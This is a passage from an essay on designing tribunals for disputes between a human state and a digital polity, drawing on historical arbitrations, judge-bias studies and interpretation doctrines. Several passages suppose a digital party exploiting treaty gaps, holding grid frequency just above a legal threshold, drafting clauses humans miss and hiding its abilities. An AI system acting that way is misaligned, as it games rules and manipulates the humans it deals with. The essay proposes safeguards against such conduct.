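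Volokh's critics also think that a good text isn't enough. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann and colleagues, 2026) says that any human or computer can put words on a page, but turning them into a legitimate act of legal interpretation takes something more, which supporters of AI interpretation have yet to explain. The Quebec Superior Court suggests one answer by quoting the legal scholar Richard Re, who points out that people usually expect the court that decides a case to give its own reasons, and are not satisfied if somebody else could supply good ones. The court also cites the Canadian Judicial Council, which says that judges alone are responsible for their decisions and may not delegate them to a program, however capable.

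Smiley and Rogers give a more practical reason for keeping a human arbitrator. The parties can then hold someone with professional duties accountable for the award. A human judge who takes bribes can lose the job and go to prison, but switching off an AI judge might not punish it at all, and another copy could take its place.

Consent may partly take the place of accountability. In *Don't Kill the Baby!*, Broyde and Mei (2024) argue that American arbitration law already lets parties choose an AI arbitrator by contract. Arbitration Matters, in *Québec*, its commentary on the Canadian case, agrees that parties may entrust some or all of the decision to an AI, and thinks they would then have little room to challenge the award over the AI's role. But Richman and Sabbath cite France and the United Arab Emirates as places that require a human arbitrator.

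For the electricity case, consent is probably the better foundation. Neither polity has authority over the other, so even a forum of human judges would get its power from the treaty. Kolt observes that existing ideas of legal legitimacy often depend on the human origins of legal institutions, and a digital polity has little reason to accept that as a neutral principle. But consent means less if the state can't understand the judge it is agreeing to. The state could sensibly agree to let an AI decide whether a program's output matches its inputs, but refuse to let one decide alone whether the state had acted reasonably.

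If humans keep the final decision, they should have to do more than sign the AI's draft. On questions they can understand, they could write down a provisional answer and their reasons before they see the draft. Writing out their reasons would help them test their first impression, and anyone reading the record could see where the AI had changed their minds.

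## How should a tribunal's membership and rules be designed for unequal parties?

Nearly every candidate for a tribunal will be either a human or a digital mind, and so will belong to the same group as one of the parties. Some human courts have had a similar problem because all their judges came from one of the two peoples whose rights were at stake.

### The courts of the conqueror

In the 1770s the Piankeshaw people sold Thomas Johnson a large tract of land in what is now Illinois and Indiana. In 1818 William M'Intosh bought the same land from the US government. Johnson's heirs sued for it, according to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, and the US Supreme Court decided the case in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823).

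Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the sellers had been in rightful possession, but he ruled for M'Intosh. European governments had claimed that "discovering" a country gave them the sole right to buy its land from the inhabitants. The United States had inherited that claim, and most American land titles depended on it. Marshall called the claim extravagant and conceded that it might conflict with natural right, but he wrote that conquest "gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny".

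Marshall's court got its authority from the government whose title was in question, which was a difficulty even though he had no reason to favour M'Intosh over Johnson's heirs. If the electricity case went to the state's own supreme court, the judges might treat both parties courteously and still feel unable to question the state's right to control the power stations. A court of the digital polity would have the same difficulty questioning the polity's claim to them.

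No Native nation was a party to the case, although the ruling determined what all of them could do with their land. Similarly, a dispute between two human companies over a server farm could lead to a ruling on what digital minds may own. A polity should therefore be able to take part in any case in which its rights are at stake, even if nobody has sued it.

### An award without a Venezuelan

In 1897 Britain and Venezuela agreed to arbitrate the boundary of British Guiana, now Guyana. Two British judges sat for Britain, two US Supreme Court justices sat for Venezuela, and a Russian lawyer presided. In October 1899 the tribunal unanimously gave Venezuela the mouth of the Orinoco river and Britain most of the other disputed land, without publishing its reasons.

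Venezuela accepted the result for six decades, then declared the award void in 1962, citing a posthumously published memorandum by Severo Mallet-Prevost, one of its American lawyers in the arbitration. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Venezuela–Guyana Territorial Dispute* says that in the memorandum Mallet-Prevost accused the tribunal's president of colluding with the British arbitrators. Guyana's lawyers reply that nothing corroborates his account, according to the Newswire's *Guyana, Venezuela, and the Essequibo*.

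Guyana asked the International Court of Justice in 2018 to confirm the border with Venezuela set by the 1899 arbitral award. *Venezuela's conduct in 1899-1962 showed acceptance of 1899 arbitral award*, from Guyana's Department of Public Information, summarises one of Guyana's main arguments, that Venezuela knew about every supposed defect by 1900, when a former foreign minister examined the award and found no sufficient ground to reopen it. He noted that the 1897 treaty hadn't required the tribunal to give reasons. Venezuela then helped to mark out the border and printed it on official maps until 1962.

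The hearings ended on 11 May 2026, and a ruling is expected early in the new year, according to Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026). Venezuela says it will not accept the Court's authority. About two-thirds of Guyana is at stake, along with oil off its coast.

Both Americans in Venezuela's seats voted for the boundary, so nobody can show that a Venezuelan arbitrator would have changed it. But a Venezuelan could have told his government whether the tribunal's president had made a deal with the British, and written reasons would have left less room for suspicion. A tribunal between two polities should include members from each and publish its reasons, especially as digital minds may have very long memories.

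### Three, three and three

Iran and the United States each appoint three of the nine members of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which they created in 1981 as part of the agreement that freed American hostages held in Tehran. Those six members choose the other three from other countries. Under the tribunal's *Tribunal Rules of Procedure* (2018), the first six appointees had 30 days to agree on the other three. Most cases go by lot to one of three chambers, each with an Iranian member, an American member and a chair from a third country.

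In *The Role of Party-Appointed Arbitrators in International Arbitration*, Mosk (1988), who was an American member of the tribunal from 1981 to 1984, explains why parties want a member of their own. He says such an arbitrator knows the party's laws and customs, makes sure the other members understand its case, and may make defeat easier to accept. Help with understanding would matter even more in the electricity case, where a digital member could explain to human colleagues what a log entry meant.

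Lawyers disagree about how loyal such a member may be. Mosk quotes a New York court that would tolerate a partisan arbitrator but not a dishonest one, while in Europe such members are generally expected to be independent. A 1977 American code of ethics advises settling the question at the start, so that everyone knows how to interpret what each member says.

Relations between the Iranian and American members of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal started badly. In August 1983 an Iranian member wrote that he had not signed four awards because two colleagues had rendered them illegally (Shafeiei, *Reason for Absence of Signature of Mr. Shafie Shafeiei*, 1983). The tribunal's *Re Judge N. Mangård* (1982) records that Iran had already claimed the right to disqualify the Swedish member, Nils Mangård, on its own. In September 1984 two Iranian members assaulted Mangård on the tribunal's steps,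 and the tribunal's work largely stopped for months until Iran replaced them.

Yet the tribunal went on to decide hundreds of cases. *A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's Jurisprudence* counts 167 final awards won at least in part by the American side and 145 won by Iran. Iranian members dissented in all but three of the 149 decisions that gave money to an American claimant. American members recorded 36 dissents from the 145 awards that Iran won. The study concludes that the appointment method made members partial, but that this may have improved the awards. Those with a dissent averaged 9,500 words, compared with 3,500 for unanimous ones, and later awards cited them almost twice as often. (They may also have been the harder cases.)

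If each side's member votes for that side, the chair decides every case. The American side won 77% of decisions under one chair and 33% under two others. The chairs weren't necessarily biased, because they served at different times and most of Iran's wins under those two were unanimous. By chamber, the American side's share of wins ranged only from 58% to 66%.

The arrangement also relied on a fund that began with $1 billion of Iranian assets. It paid successful American claimants, so they didn't depend on Iran's willingness to obey each award. Iran was required to replenish the fund but stopped doing so in the 1990s. Settlements produced about three-quarters of the $2.14 billion that American claimants had received by 1998.

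A human polity and a digital one would have more trouble finding neutral arbitrators than Iran and the United States did. Those two countries could use arbitrators from Sweden and France, but there may be no third kind of mind. A software copy of a human brain was once human and is now digital, so each side might suspect it of belonging to the other. An AI judge may favour related AI systems. If each side struck names from a shared list, the digital polity would probably be better at predicting which ones to strike.

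Mixed panels also bring the inequality into the judges' private discussions, so the rule that delegates must think at human pace should apply to judges too. Even at that pace, a digital judge could argue better than its human colleagues.

### Bias in both directions

Human judges may be biased against digital minds, and this risk is at least as serious as an AI judge's preference for its own family. Marshall described Native Americans as "fierce savages" and offered this as some excuse for taking their land. A human judge could easily think that stopping the servers that run a digital mind hurts nobody.

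Human judges could be too harsh on a digital party or too trusting of it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In the electricity case, a judge might forgive an engineer for a forecast that was 200 megawatts too high but take the same error by the digital polity as a sign of bad faith. However, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Both papers are about software tools, and it is unclear how people would treat digital minds that claimed rights.

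There is also some evidence of the reverse bias. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had language models choose products, papers and films from short descriptions. The models preferred items another language model had described, and did so more often than people did.

A tribunal can hide the parties' identities from its judges on some questions. For example, judges checking whether a program's output follows from its inputs need to know only what party A and party B say. Hiding identities won't work for a claim about 4.6 lost years of thinking, because only one side could bring it, so the claim would reveal who brought it.

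The forum can also test its human judges before appointing them. Measuring a small bias takes hundreds of test cases, which is too many for one human to hear, but the forum can give one case to each of hundreds of candidates. Half would judge a false forecast by a human utility, and half the same forecast by a digital polity. Comparing the two groups' rulings would measure the bias of the whole pool, which would help the polities decide how many human judges to accept.

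### Seven judges who count as 1.75

Adding judges seems like an easy way to reduce error, but it works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose seven judges each estimate the damages, and the forum takes the average. Each estimate has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of K estimates is then

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)r)/K.

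If each judge's error has variance σ², the average error of K independent judges has variance σ²/K. If the errors have pairwise correlation r, K judges are as good as K/(1 + (K − 1)r) independent ones. For example, seven judges with r = 0.5 are as good as 1.75 independent judges.

| Number of judges | Effective number, r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.4 | 1.75 |
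| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 2 |

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, the average of a thousand judges' estimates is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent judges' estimates. This comparison is exact only for averages, but correlated errors also limit how much adding judges helps when they vote.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small AI models at marking answers right or wrong, then formed all ten possible juries of three from the best five. Alone, the best models were right about 89% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, a majority of three would be right about 97% of the time, but voting added only 0.06 percentage points, so their errors must have overlapped heavily. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the automatic marking that the study treated as correct. Carro and colleagues also found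 no significant gain in accuracy from adding AI judges.

Human and digital judges might complement each other if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.5 when they are the same kind and only 0.1 when one is human and the other digital. A panel of four humans and three digital minds would then be worth about 2.7 independent judges, compared with 1.75 for seven judges of one kind. Just one human and one digital mind would be worth 1.8. These correlations are invented, and the real one between humans and digital minds could be higher, because a digital mind trained largely on human writing might share many human mistakes.

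The formula deals only with random errors. If all seven judges undervalue lost thinking time by half, averaging their estimates preserves the mistake. A mixed panel could also help here if the two groups lean in opposite directions, but their biases may not be equally strong.

### Reading words the other side chose

A better drafter can gain an advantage years before a dispute, so a forum also needs rules for interpreting the treaty. Many legal systems interpret an unclear term against the party that supplied it. That party could have written more clearly, and the rule gives it a reason to do so. If the polity wrote that forecasts must be "careful", and the word could reasonably mean either honest or accurate, the forum would choose the meaning that helps the state.

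This rule has two weaknesses here. First, treaties usually have several authors, and the polity could lead the state's negotiators to propose the words it wanted. Second, the polity could draft a clear clause whose disadvantages no human noticed, and then there would be no ambiguity to interpret.

English law has a separate doctrine, undue influence, for bargains between people who trust each other. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, given nearly all her property to its superior and later left. The Court of Appeal presumed undue influence because she had taken a vow of obedience and had no independent advice, but she lost because she had waited about six years to sue. Under the modern rule, from *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the presumption requires a relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for an explanation. The stronger party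 must then show that the other acted freely.

If a state came to rely on the digital polity for advice about its grid, and then signed a supply treaty that heavily favored the polity, the forum could presume undue influence. The polity could rebut this by showing that the state had competent, independent advice. The presumption wouldn't cover hard bargaining between parties who were openly opposed. A party that understood the doctrine well could also make a one-sided bargain look ordinary.

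American courts go further for treaties with Native nations, reading them as the Native signatories would have understood them. In the 1850s several nations in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish "in common with all citizens". The state later argued that these words meant only an equal chance to catch fish. In *Washington v. Washington State Commercial Passenger Fishing Vessel Association* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the nations were entitled to a share of the catch, up to half. They had negotiated through interpreters in a trade language with a small vocabulary, and were unlikely to have given up so much land for only a chance to compete for fish.

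This canon fits a digital polity's treaties better than the other two doctrines because it doesn't require an ambiguous word or a relationship of trust. A court needs evidence of what the weaker side understood, but the parties can easily create it before signing. The state could write down in plain language what it thinks each clause requires, and the polity would have to correct any mistakes. A clause that nobody can explain in plain language probably shouldn't be in the treaty.

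The digital polity might need the same protection. Humans may well write the first treaties while digital minds are few and have no lawyers of their own. If so, forums should read those treaties as the digital signatories understood them, even if the polity has since become the stronger side.

The canon of generous interpretation is also of little use if one side can repeal the text. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override treaties with Native nations.

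### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, an American law professor, compared precise rules with open standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The main difference is that lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, while a court decides afterwards what a standard requires. Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to apply.

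Suppose a rule that precisely defines an emergency costs $100,000 to negotiate and $1,000 to apply in each dispute, while an open standard costs $10,000 to negotiate and $6,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 18 disputes. A rule therefore makes sense for grid frequency, which crosses thresholds constantly, but a standard is better for events that happen once a century.

Kaplow also counts the cost of finding out what the law requires before acting. This cost matters more when the parties are unequal. A digital polity could cheaply analyse how judges would apply a standard such as "reasonable" in thousands of situations, while a state would have to pay lawyers to study each one. Standards also give the better advocate more to argue about. Both are reasons for the weaker side to prefer rules, although the stronger side is better at finding gaps in them.

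The treaty could combine the two by keeping the 49.5-hertz threshold for cutting supply and adding that deliberately holding the frequency just above it has the same legal effect as letting it fall below. Tax laws contain similar clauses against avoidance. The judges would still have to decide why the polity held the frequency at 49.6 hertz, but that is a much narrower question of judgment than whether a power cut was reasonable.

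### Choosing between two figures

Final-offer arbitration also reduces argument. Each side names a figure, and the arbitrator must pick one of the two. American baseball has used it for players' salaries since the 1970s. Because the arbitrator can't split the difference, an extreme demand is more likely to lose, and the arbitrator only has to decide which figure is closer to the right one.

But the procedure favors the side that better predicts the arbitrator. Suppose the arbitrator's view of the damages follows a bell curve with a mean of $50 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. If both sides know only this, game theory predicts that their offers will fall about 1.25 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The polity asks for $62.5 million and the state offers $37.5 million. Each wins half the time, so the average award is $50 million.

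Now suppose the polity can predict both the arbitrator's figure and the state's offer exactly. If the arbitrator thinks $50 million is right and the state offers $37.5 million, the polity can ask for just under $62.5 million and be sure of winning. If the arbitrator favours $60 million, it can ask for just under $82.5 million. Its average award rises to about $63.5 million. The state does best by offering $50 million, but the polity still gets $58 million on average.

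Drawing the arbitrator by lot after both offers are in would remove most of this advantage. The polity would then know only the spread of views in the pool, which the state could learn too. With that safeguard, final offers seem well suited to setting an amount of money, but they are a bad way to decide whether the forecasts were false, because neither side would have a figure to offer.

### What a victory is worth as evidence

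When one side argues much better, its victories are weaker evidence that it was right. Suppose each side is right in 50 of 100 disputes, and the stronger side wins 90% of the cases in which it is right and 70% of those in which it is wrong. It would then win 80 disputes and be right in 45 of them, or about 56%.

| | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side is right (50 cases) | 45 | 5 |
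| Weaker side is right (50 cases) | 35 | 15 |
| Chance that the winner is right | 45/80 = 56% | 15/20 = 75% |

A win for the stronger side should barely change our minds, since it raises the chance that this side was right only from 50% to 56%. A win for the weaker side raises its chance of being right from 50% to 75%.

Always ruling for the weaker side would give the right result in 50 cases, while following the arguments gives it in 60. It would be better to require the stronger side to provide more than argument. The forum could require it to establish disputed facts to a probability of, say, 70%, when winning the argument gets it only to 56%. If it also produces sealed meter readings that are five times more likely to exist if its account is true than if it is false, and that are independent of the argument, the probability rises to 87%. An honest polity that expected this rule would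 keep sealed readings, but one that learned of it after the power cut could lose a good case.

The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) shows a more cautious way to adjust the burden of proof. British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Britain couldn't investigate on Albanian territory. The International Court of Justice refused to shift the burden just because Albania controlled the area, but it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A state that can't search the digital polity's machines could ask for the same latitude in proving that the polity knew its forecasts were false.

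### Objections to tilted rules

Rules that favour the weaker side may encourage it to bring false claims. Suppose a claim for $20 million costs the state $1 million to bring. The claim is worth bringing if its chance of success exceeds 5%. In the table, the state already wins 10% of the cases it deserves to lose. If rules favouring the state raised that to 30%, a false claim would bring in $6 million on average.

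False claims would also undermine the reason for the tilt. If they became so common that the weaker side was right in only 25 of 100 disputes, then at the original win rates it would win 7.5 of the cases it deserved to win and 7.5 of the others, so only half its victories would be right. The forum would have to keep checking how often each side was right, and could make the state pay the polity's costs when a claim turned out to be dishonest.

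Rules tilted against the stronger side may also drive it away, since it obeys only while obeying benefits it more than defiance. Iran stayed in a tribunal that it often accused of bias, perhaps partly because it won almost half of the final awards. A digital polity that lost nearly every case because of the burden of proof would have much less reason to stay. But it might accept a stricter burden in disputes about its own logs if the state accepted the same burden in disputes about the state's power stations.

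A third objection is that the tribunal may not know which side is stronger. Britain was far more powerful than Albania, but Albania controlled the evidence. Nigeria was richer than P&ID but argued its case much worse. A state with excellent AI counsel might out-argue a digital polity that sent a slow delegate. If the rules favoured the weaker side, each party would have a reason to hide its abilities, and the stronger party would probably be better at hiding them.

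Most of the rules above can avoid this problem because they depend on narrower facts, such as who wrote a clause, who relied on whose advice, or whose machines hold the logs. These facts can favour different parties in the same case. If the polity controls the demand logs and the state controls the records from its power stations, each would carry the heavier burden on its own records.
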